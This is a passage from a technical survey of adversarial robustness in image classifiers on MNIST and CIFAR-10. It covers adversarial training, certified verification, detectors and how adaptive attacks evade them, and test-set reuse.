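Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may lower it. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack from one starting point, 4 points more than against their strongest attack. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) cites a later attack that lowered the network's accuracy to 88.79%. Weak attacks can even make a network look more robust than is possible. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) had already used a similar min-max objective on MNIST, and Mądry and colleagues point out that it reports 70% accuracy with a budget of 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than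 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier could reach 70% against the strongest attack.

Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as an ensemble of four attacks. RobustBench, a public ranking based on it, lists 98 CIFAR-10 networks tested with a budget of 8/255. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top network is a WideResNet-94-16, which has 94 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. An 18-layer network does much worse, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports 50.09% and 49.40% for two established training methods.

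*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives the most direct recent comparison of digits and photographs, using the same seven-layer design for both. After adversarial training, the design scored 93.83% on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 41.99% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was more than twice as high on MNIST even though the budget there was almost ten times as large.

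### How a threshold protects digits

Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, with the threshold at 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can brighten a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or darken a white one from 1 to 0.7. Rounding restores both exactly. A grey pixel at 0.4 is vulnerable, because the attacker can raise it to 0.7 and it then rounds to 1 instead of 0. In general, an attacker can flip a pixel with value v only if

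0.5 − ε ≤ v ≤ 0.5 + ε

which for ε = 0.3 means values between 0.2 and 0.8. Few MNIST pixels fall in that range, and most of those that do lie along the edges of strokes.

Adversarial training discovers something similar without being told to. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter calculates

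max(0, αx − β)

for each pixel x, with constants α and β, so its output stays at zero until the pixel passes a certain brightness. The layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

It is less clear how much of the robustness comes from thresholds alone. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD defeated it on every test image. Schott and colleagues rounded all pixels to 0 or 1 before training and testing an otherwise ordinary network, and it kept 64% accuracy with a budget of 0.3. The same kind of network without rounding scored 0%, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 88%. One likely reason rounding worked better than the hand-built features is that it removes changes to both black and white pixels, while the filter above blocks changes only to dark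 ones. If a white pixel falls from 1 to 0.7, the filter's output falls too.

### What happens when the pixel values change

If this explanation is correct, making digits greyer should make them harder to defend, and making photographs more black-and-white should make them easier. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, tested both. They blurred each digit and kept the brighter of the original and blurred values at every pixel, which surrounds the strokes with grey. For photographs, they pushed each colour value x away from mid-grey with the formula

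x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image stays the same, and as p grows all pixel values approach 0 or 1. At p = 8, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83. New networks were trained and tested on each version, using PGD with perturbations of up to 0.3 for the greyscale sets and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, attacked |
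|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most blurred | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, rounded to 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

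Blurring the digits hardly affects ordinary accuracy but lowers accuracy under attack by 12 points. Moving the colour values in photographs away from mid-grey raises accuracy under attack from 43.2% to 78.1% at level 8. At that level, even the value closest to mid-grey has moved to 0.63 or 0.37, so an attack with a budget of 8/255 cannot push it across 0.5. The garments in Fashion-MNIST contain a lot of grey and are much harder to defend than digits. Reducing them to outlines removes most of the difference, but also removes information that an ordinary classifier needs.

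Rounding is a poor general defence. It lowers ordinary accuracy by less than a point on MNIST but by almost 15 points on CIFAR-10, because the shape of the strokes identifies a digit, while shading and colour help identify an animal. The test is also easier than real use, because Ding and colleagues' attacker starts from a photograph that is already rounded. Someone attacking an original photograph could push any value close to the threshold across it before the classifier rounded it.

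Ding and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first is that an attacker has fewer possible changes on a black-and-white image, because black pixels can only get brighter and white ones can only get darker. But letting the attack push pixel values below 0 and above 1 lowered accuracy by 2 points on rounded digits and by at most 0.3 on the other versions. The second is that rounding moves the classes further apart. Ding and colleagues tested this by reducing the contrast of rounded digits until their classes were as close together as those of blurred digits. A network trained on the low-contrast digits still resisted 98.5% of attacks, compared with 89.6% for the blurred ones. They do not settle on an explanation, but the threshold account fits this result well. In the low-contrast digits, black is about 0.1 and white about 0.9, so a change of 0.3 still cannot move either across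 0.5.

Their paper also proves that a task can have a perfectly accurate classifier but no robust one. Imagine images of 784 independent random pixels, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1. If the label depends on whether one particular pixel is above 0.5, a perfect classifier exists, and the attacker can change its answer only when that pixel is between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens in 20% of images. If the label depends on whether all the pixels add up to more than 392, a perfect classifier also exists, but the attacker can shift the total by 78, and for most images the total is within 16 of the boundary. By Ding and colleagues' formula, the attacker succeeds on at least 1 − 1/(4 · 784 · 0.1²), or 96.8%, of these images.

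Networks trained on photographs also lose more of their robustness on new images, and pixel values may not fully explain why. Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on 90.3% of its training images but only 43.2% of test images. On MNIST, the two figures were 99.3% and 95.1%. Adding training images kept improving the CIFAR-10 result, but made little difference on MNIST beyond about 27,000 images.

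### Proving that no attack can succeed

A verifier tries to prove that no change within the budget can alter a network's answer. For each wrong class i, it looks for the smallest possible value of the margin

z_y(x′) − z_i(x′)

over all allowed images x′, where z_y is the logit of the correct class. If the smallest margin is above zero for every wrong class, the network is certified on that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this succeeds.

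A toy network with one pixel shows the two main approaches. Suppose the pixel is at 0.6 and the budget is 0.3, so x can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The network has two hidden units and a margin m:

a = max(0, x − 0.5)
b = max(0, x − 0.4)
m = 0.3 + a − b

*Interval bound propagation* calculates the lowest and highest value of each unit, layer by layer. Here a lies between 0 and 0.4 and b between 0 and 0.5, so the margin could be as low as 0.3 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.2. The proof fails only because the method treats a and b as independent, when in fact a is 0.4 whenever b is 0.5.

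*Complete verification* gives the exact answer by splitting the problem according to which units are active:

- If x is at most 0.4, both units are zero and the margin is 0.3.
- If x is between 0.4 and 0.5, only b is active. The margin is 0.7 − x, which is at least 0.2.
- If x is at least 0.5, both are active and the margin is always 0.2.

The smallest margin is 0.2, so the network is certified. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the minimum is easy to find. But n units that could be active or inactive give up to 2ⁿ cases, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Modern verifiers calculate tighter bounds than plain intervals give, to rule out many cases at once.

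This is why certification research uses small networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) certifies an MNIST network with 166,406 adjustable weights and a CIFAR-10 network with 416,506. Even at this scale, photographs need far more computing power. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster of machines with four H100 graphics processors each for complete verification of every data set except MNIST.

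A small network can still be very hard to verify if its training did not prepare it. Melis and colleagues gave a verifier 1,000 seconds for each image, and it could not certify any of the first ten for their adversarially trained networks, on MNIST or any other set. Those networks may well be robust, but nobody can prove it in a reasonable time. Certified training therefore adds the interval bounds to the loss:

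(1 − α) · loss on attacked images + α · loss calculated from the worst-case interval bounds

The second term pushes the network towards weights for which even crude intervals give a positive margin. A larger α makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy on clean images. For the first term, Melis and colleagues train the network to give an attacked image the same probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean one. The table shows their results.

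| Data set and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

These are the highest certified accuracies in their comparison, except on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where SortNet reached 40.39% with a special design that limits how much the output can change when the input does. The last two columns give an upper and a lower limit on each network's true robustness. For MNIST with a budget of 0.3, it must lie between 93.98% and 94.64%, a range of only 66 test images. The loss in clean accuracy from certification, measured against the teacher, was 0.6 points on digits but almost 20 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The six methods that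 Melis and colleagues compared on MNIST at 0.3 all had certified accuracies between 93.40% and 93.98%, so this test no longer distinguishes them well.

Black-and-white pixels also make robustness easier to prove. Ding and colleagues used an earlier certification method to certify 97.0% of rounded MNIST digits but only 62.3% of the originals.

### Analysis by synthesis

All these networks learn to resist one kind of change, a limited change to each pixel. Schott and colleagues built a classifier to resist other kinds as well. It chooses the digit most likely to have produced the image. Their method, analysis by synthesis (ABS), has four steps.

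1. Train ten variational autoencoders, one on the images of each digit. Each learns to turn short codes z into images G_c(z) of its own digit c.
2. For a new image x, search each autoencoder for the code that best reproduces it. The search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one in 50 gradient steps.
3. Score each digit by how close its best image comes, with a penalty for unusual codes:
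   score_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]
4. Choose the digit with the highest score. If all ten scores are very low, a constant in the formula makes the ten probabilities nearly equal.

The distance in the score automatically gives some protection. Suppose the closest 4 is at a distance of 3 from the image and the closest 9 is at a distance of 5. Moving the image by a distance d takes it at most d further from the 4 and at most d closer to the 9, so if the penalties are equal, the attacker has to move it by at least 1 to change the answer. By a similar argument, ABS is guaranteed to withstand changes of 0.69 on average.

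That figure is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With an L2 limit of 1.5, an attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.05 or turn two pixels from black to white. The L0 distance is the number of changed pixels, and the L∞ distance, the one usually limited, is the largest change to any pixel. Schott and colleagues tried many attacks on each classifier and kept the most successful one for each image. Binary ABS is a version of ABS that rounds the pixels first.

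| Classifier | Clean | L∞, budget 0.3 | L2, budget 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |

Mądry and colleagues' network has the best L∞ result and the worst L0 result. Changing four pixels fools it on half of the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. A threshold gives no protection when a pixel can change from black to white. Mądry and colleagues had reported good accuracy with an L2 budget of 4.5, but they tested the network with PGD, which relies on gradients. Schott and colleagues' most effective L2 attack uses only the network's classifications, not its gradients, and it fooled the network on half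 of the images with changes of 1.4 or less. The thresholds probably made the gradients uninformative, so the original test overstated the network's robustness.

No classifier in the table is best by all three measures, and the ranking can depend on the exact budget. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy drops sharply just above that. At 0.35, Binary ABS would have been well ahead. The images that fool ABS usually look like a mixture of two digits, so its mistakes are easier for a person to understand. But ABS is slow, because it searches ten autoencoders for every image, and it has not been shown to work on photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

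### When the correct answer changes

Robust accuracy counts a classifier as correct if it keeps its answer for every image within the budget, which makes sense only if the true class stays the same too. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the opposite failure, invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a small change turns the image into a different digit but the classifier keeps its old answer.

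Rounding shows how this can happen. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can add new strokes at a brightness of 0.4 and fade the old ones to 0.6. A person sees two sets of grey strokes of almost equal brightness and may well read a different digit. In a classifier that rounds each pixel at 0.5, the rounding removes the new strokes and restores the old ones exactly. With a budget of 0.3, the old strokes are at 0.7 and the new ones at 0.3, so the original digit is easier to recognise.

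*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured how often people change their answer when a digit is altered. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then moved every pixel towards that image as far as the perturbation budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary digits, and a label counted as changed if at least 70% chose the same new one.

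| Budget | Label changed, made by program | Label changed, made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They then compared people's new labels with the answers of several classifiers. On the successful images with a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, ABS 14%, and both Binary ABS and Mądry and colleagues' network 0%. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but the pattern was similar at a budget of 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often.

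Certification does not prevent this. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the images made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even where that label is no longer right.

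The same figures limit how high certified accuracy should be. If 21% of test digits have some image within 0.3 that people label differently, a classifier that always agreed with people would also label those images differently, so its certified accuracy could be at most 79%. Melis and colleagues' network reaches 93.98%. The 21% comes from only 100 images and could be off by about 8 points, but that is too little to explain a gap of 15. Some of the network's certificates at 0.3 therefore almost certainly cover images that people would label differently, and raising certified accuracy further at that distance may make a classifier worse.

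A classifier can be too robust in this way without losing accuracy on ordinary test digits, because MNIST contains almost no images halfway between two digits. The classifier can also rely on features that separate the classes in MNIST but do not define them. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and hard to change within the budget, but does not make a digit an 8. Rotating and shifting the images during adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, though still less often than an ordinary network did.

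A smaller budget, such as 0.1, is easier to justify, but certified accuracy at that budget is already 98.53%, which leaves little room for improvement. A smaller budget also does not remove the trade-off. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on the altered digits. Jacobsen and colleagues add that a single budget may not suit every digit, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a measure of distance that always matches people's judgement is at least as hard as building a perfect classifier.

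For photographs, the usual limit of 8/255 is well below the level at which this problem is known to appear. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. Some researchers were already training networks to withstand changes of 32/255.

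## Can adversarial digits be detected?

Several detectors catch most adversarial digits if the attacker does not know a detector is in use. An attacker who does know can usually evade them, although on MNIST this sometimes takes changes large enough for a person to notice. One of the most impressive early results relied on MNIST's black border and did not hold for photographs. There is also a theoretical reason to expect difficulty. Given unlimited computing time, anyone could turn a detector that withstands all changes up to a certain size into a classifier that withstands changes up to half that size.

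### Why flag an image instead of classifying it?

By 2017, researchers had proposed many ways to classify altered images correctly, but most did not work. Detection looked easier because a detector only has to flag an altered 4 as abnormal, without recognizing it as a 4. Adding a detector can also leave the classifier unchanged, which avoids the loss of accuracy on clean images that robust training often causes.

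Early detectors assumed that adversarial images differ from natural ones in some measurable way. That may be true of the images one attack produces but false of those another attack could produce, so a test result depends on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, consider three cases:

- An unaware attacker targets the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
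- A fully informed attacker knows the detector, including its weights, and looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts.
- A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its makers trained it, but has neither the detector itself nor the exact training data.

Only the last two cases count as adaptive evaluation. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the standard assumption should be that the attacker has full knowledge of the defense, as in cryptography, where the method is public and only an easily replaced key stays secret.

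### Ten detectors on two data sets

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers, using an MNIST network with 99.4% accuracy and a CIFAR-10 network with 91.5%. Their attack searches for the smallest change, measured by L2 distance, that produces a chosen wrong answer. Without a detector, the average change on MNIST was 2.05. A useful detector should either catch the altered images or force the attacker to make larger, more visible changes. In the table, a false alarm is an unaltered image that the detector flags.

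| Detector | Unaware attacker, MNIST | Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Informed attacker's average change on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an eleventh class for adversarial images | Caught 98.5% | Caught 70% with 40% false alarms | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on adversarial images | Caught 98% | Caught 70% with 40% false alarms | 2.31 |
| Network that reads the classifier's inner layers | – | Caught 81% with 28% false alarms | – |
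| Principal components of the pixels | Worked | Failed | Evaded, no figure |
| Classifier limited to the first principal components | – | – | Below that for an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers (first stage) | Caught 62% with 37% false alarms | Caught 56% with 40% false alarms | – |
| Statistical comparison of two batches | Failed with 100 images | Failed with 10,000 images | – |
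| Kernel density | Worked | Failed | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% | Caught 95% | 3.68 |
| Blurring the image first | Stopped 80% of weaker attacks | – | No increase |

A high score against an unaware attacker can mean little. The first two detectors caught almost every adversarial digit from such an attacker, but the informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. Keeping the weights secret hardly helped, since a partly informed attacker who trained a substitute on different digits still beat the eleventh-class detector 98% of the time.

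Weak attacks also make detectors look better than they are. On CIFAR-10, the network that reads inner layers caught 99% of the images from two simpler attacks, but only 81% of those from a stronger attack, with many false alarms.

Dropout was the most resistant method overall. On CIFAR-10, the informed attacker had to make changes five times as large, though people still could not see them. The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack, and if they had stopped there, they would have reported a fairly robust detector. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time.

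### The black border of MNIST

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies, called components, and orders them from most variation to least. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so there are 784 components. The first ones describe broad differences between digits, and the last ones describe patterns that digits rarely contain.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, measured how strongly an image uses each principal component and divided the result by the training images' standard deviation for that component. They calculated the variance of these scaled values from the 700th component onwards and treated a high variance as a sign of an adversarial image. On MNIST, the AUROC was a perfect 1 for both attacks they tested. For one of them, every altered digit was more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average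 for clean digits.

Carlini and Wagner reproduced the difference on MNIST and traced it to the way the data set was made:

1. Each MNIST digit fits in a box in the middle of the image, 20 by 20 pixels according to the makers and 24 by 24 according to Carlini and Wagner. Either size leaves a border that is almost always black.
2. Pixels that are almost always zero hardly vary, so the last components consist mainly of border pixels. The last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set.
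3. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so for each of these components it is less than 10⁻¹⁵ of the digits' overall spread. Dividing by such a small number turns a change of one millionth of that spread into more than a billion standard deviations.
4. A typical attack slightly brightens some border pixels, so the scaled values become enormous.

In effect, the detector checks whether the border is black. Dirt on the page or scanner noise would probably trigger it too. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images in that dataset.

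Hendrycks and Gimpel had also reported good results on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 1 and 0.928 for their two attacks. The results most likely disagree because Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest possible change. Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to evade their own detector, but their search produced no adversarial digits. Carlini and Wagner later evaded it on MNIST, which showed that the earlier search had failed because it was too weak.

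### Kernel density: best on digits, useless on photographs

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, look at the features φ(x) in a network's last hidden layer. If the network assigns image x to class t, their score measures how closely the training images of that class surround it:

KDE(x) = (1 / |X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²), summed over all training images s in X_t

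Here X_t is the set of training images of class t, |X_t| is the number of images in that set, and the bandwidth σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. Carlini and Wagner print the formula without the minus sign, which would make the score rise with distance.

Suppose σ = 1 and a class has three training images. If their distances from a new image are 1, 1 and 2, their contributions are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.02, and the score is 0.25. If the distances are 2, 2 and 3, the score is 0.01. The detector flags images with low scores, because an altered 4 that the network reads as a 9 should still lie some way from the real 9s.

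On MNIST, this method worked against the unaware attacker and gave the most protection of the ten methods against the informed attacker. The average change needed rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method is in effect a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and that similar classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST. However, an attacker with only 5% of the training digits did as well as one with all of them.

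On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial images had a higher score than the photographs they came from. A detector that flags low scores would therefore usually flag the original before the altered copy.

Feinman and colleagues had found almost the opposite. In their tests, 92% of CIFAR-10 images altered with another of Carlini and Wagner's attacks had a lower density than the originals. The size of the changes may explain much of the difference, since Feinman and colleagues' attacks may have pushed the images far enough from natural photographs to lower their density. The average L2 change was 2.70 in their test, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed only about 0.17 to fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 network. The two teams also used different networks.

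### Did later work follow the advice?

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers never to test a detector on MNIST alone. In their study, methods that had been tested only on MNIST usually had one of three problems on CIFAR-10: they did not allow an accurate classifier, failed completely, or were easier to attack than the other methods.

They also ask researchers to report the share of attacks caught together with the share of clean images wrongly flagged, and at least the share of attacks caught when 1% of clean images are flagged. Accuracy alone is ambiguous because very different detectors can have the same score. On equal numbers of clean and altered images, a detector that catches 20% of attacks without any false alarms has an accuracy of 60%, and so does one that catches 70% of attacks but flags half of the clean images. The first might be useful, but the second would be intolerable in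 most applications. They also recommend using strong attacks, attacking the detector itself and publishing the code. The makers of seven of the ten detectors had not published theirs.

Some later researchers ignored much of this. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) used a filter from research on finding hidden messages in images. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and flags an image if the predictions are too far off. They tested it only on MNIST and only with attacks on the classifier. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, it caught every attack on an ordinary network with no false alarms, but only 4.7% of attacks on Mądry and colleagues' robust network. The attacker knew nothing about the detector in either case, so a detector can fail merely because someone replaces the classifier. Here it failed because attacks on the robust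 network changed neighbouring pixels more evenly, which made them easier for the filter to predict.

Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, also used only MNIST. For each image, they mapped how much each pixel affects the predicted digit's score. They trained ten small networks, one for each digit, to compress and reproduce the maps of clean images, and flagged any image whose map the network reproduced badly. With a budget of 0.1, the average AUROC was 0.96 for a one-step attack and 0.99 for two stronger ones. They did plot detection against false alarms, but they did not attack the detector, so their results are comparable to the 2017 study's results for trained detectors when the attacker didn't know about them.

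*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review with its own experiments, compared detectors on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, but using more data sets does not make up for its assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Carlini and colleagues had already written that there is no justification for studying such an attacker, since stopping one is the bare minimum and is little evidence that a detector can stop other attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner regret not making this explicit in their 2017 paper and discourage researchers from citing it to support such tests.

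### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a link between the two goals. Call a detector robust on an image x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a budget ε. The following procedure uses such a detector to classify any altered version x′ within ε/2 of x:

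1. Give x′ to the detector. If the detector accepts it, use the label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search must succeed, because the original x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector must label it correctly too. A detector robust at a budget of 0.3 thus gives a classifier robust at 0.15. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

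Conversely, a classifier that is robust to perturbations of size ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to perturbations of size ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2 of it, so it also rejects clean images that lie within ε/2 of a boundary between classes. If computing time is ignored, the option to reject images at most doubles the perturbation size that a defence can withstand.

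The main caveat is that the procedure must search every image within the budget, which takes too much computing time to be feasible for a neural network. It therefore cannot produce a practical classifier, and the proof does not rule out a fast, robust detector. Tramèr argues that such a detector would still be surprising, because the procedure needs no extra training data and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. It is not known whether extra computation at test time could make classifiers much more robust. The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image.

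Tramèr used the theorem as a quick check on published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. The table shows the three claims for MNIST.

| Detector's budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier's accuracy at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| L2 distance of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
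| L2 distance of 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |

The last claim, by Raghuram and colleagues, cannot be right against the strongest attack. A distance of 8.9 is greater than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could often replace a 4 with a genuine 9. The adaptive attacks they tested must have been too weak. Most of the other detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks.

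Certified results, which no attack can overturn, agree well with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 39% with a budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% with twice that budget, 8/255.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests still differ in how much the attacker knows and which images they use. *VoteAlign* (2026) protects CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, and tests its detector on attacks aimed only at the classifier. *USAD* (2026) gives the attacker full access to both classifier and detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) runs experiments on three sets of photographs and includes a test in which the attacker knows about the detector. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*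 (2025) runs all its experiments on CIFAR-10.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) directly attacked each detector they compared, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, another set of photographs. They used an attack budget of 8/255 and set thresholds to give about 5% false alarms. Softmax confidence, energy and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, all common scores for detecting unfamiliar images, missed between 97% and 100% of attacks. On CIFAR-10 their AUROCs were below 0.03, far worse than guessing, because the attacker had made the altered images score as more normal than the real ones.

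Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector uses a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. They train it to give the original label to images that fool the classifier and also challenge the verifier. The detector flags an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too little probability. It missed 57% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 51% on STL-10. At 1% false alarms, the rate Carlini and Wagner had asked for, it caught only 22% to 29% of attacks. Its performance depended nearly entirely on training against informed attacks. Without that training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in one comparison. The training did not protect against every kind of change to an image, and an attack limited by L2 distance evaded the verifier about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

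These modest figures easily pass Tramèr's check. For CIFAR-10, subtracting the verifier's false alarms and missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100% leaves about 30%, well below the 79% that the best classifier in Tramèr's survey scored at half the budget.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) directly compare digits and photographs in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. Their method uses the margin, the gap between the largest logit and the next. If a small change to the image can only change the logits by a limited amount, an altered image that has just crossed into the wrong class must still have a small margin. Flagging every image with a small enough margin then catches every successful attack within the allowed size of change, but it also flags clean images near a boundary. For ordinary networks, they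 must estimate the limit on how much the logits can change separately for each image, so the guarantee covers only some of the attacks that the detector catches.

| L2 budget | False alarms, MNIST | False alarms, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% to 1% | about 30% |
| 0.5 | 8% to 8.5% | about 93% |
| 1.0 | 17% to 17.5% | – |
| 2.0 | about 47% | – |

The detectors caught every tested attack at all these budgets. The method looks practical for digits and useless for photographs at a budget of 0.5, which is small for digits but large for photographs. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, fooling an unprotected network took an average change of about 2 on MNIST and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, so 0.5 is about a quarter of the average for digits and three times the average for photographs. At a budget of 2.0, roughly what an attack on digits needs, nearly half of the clean digits set off false alarms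 too. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ, but it suggests that digits are easier to protect here mainly because they lie further from the boundaries between classes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack designed to make the wrong answer win by a large margin. None of the resulting images got past the detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8% did on ImageNet. Adversarial training, which made the classifier more robust, cut the detector's false alarms on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

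## Are the test sets flawed or worn out by reuse?

The standard test sets make classifiers look slightly better than they are, but still rank them almost correctly after decades of reuse. Two researchers recovered 50,000 MNIST test digits that nobody had used. Every classifier they tried made somewhat more errors on these digits, but the ranking hardly changed. Audits have found wrong labels on fewer than 1% of the test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wrong labels matter more in tests of error detection, because a good digit classifier makes so few errors that mislabelled images can account for a large share of them.

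### Fifty thousand lost digits

MNIST has no separate images for tuning, which tempts researchers to choose settings by their results on the test digits. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) warned of this "training on the testing data". Now that hundreds of papers have used the same 10,000 test digits, some of the reported progress might apply only to them. The best check is a fresh test set from the same source. The 50,000 test digits that MNIST's makers never released would provide one, but they disappeared.

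Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recreated the missing digits from the NIST archive. The published description of MNIST's processing left out details such as how to crop a digit and how to round its centre, so they wrote a program to reproduce it, then repeatedly compared the output with the real training digits, studied the worst matches and corrected the program. In the final reconstruction, called QMNIST, the largest pixel difference between a recreated training digit and the original was typically 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, although 147 of the 60,000 training digits were shifted by one pixel.

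A LeNet-5 network trained on MNIST misread 0.82% of the usual test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions, so the reconstruction makes no real difference. The network misread 1.08% of the lost digits.

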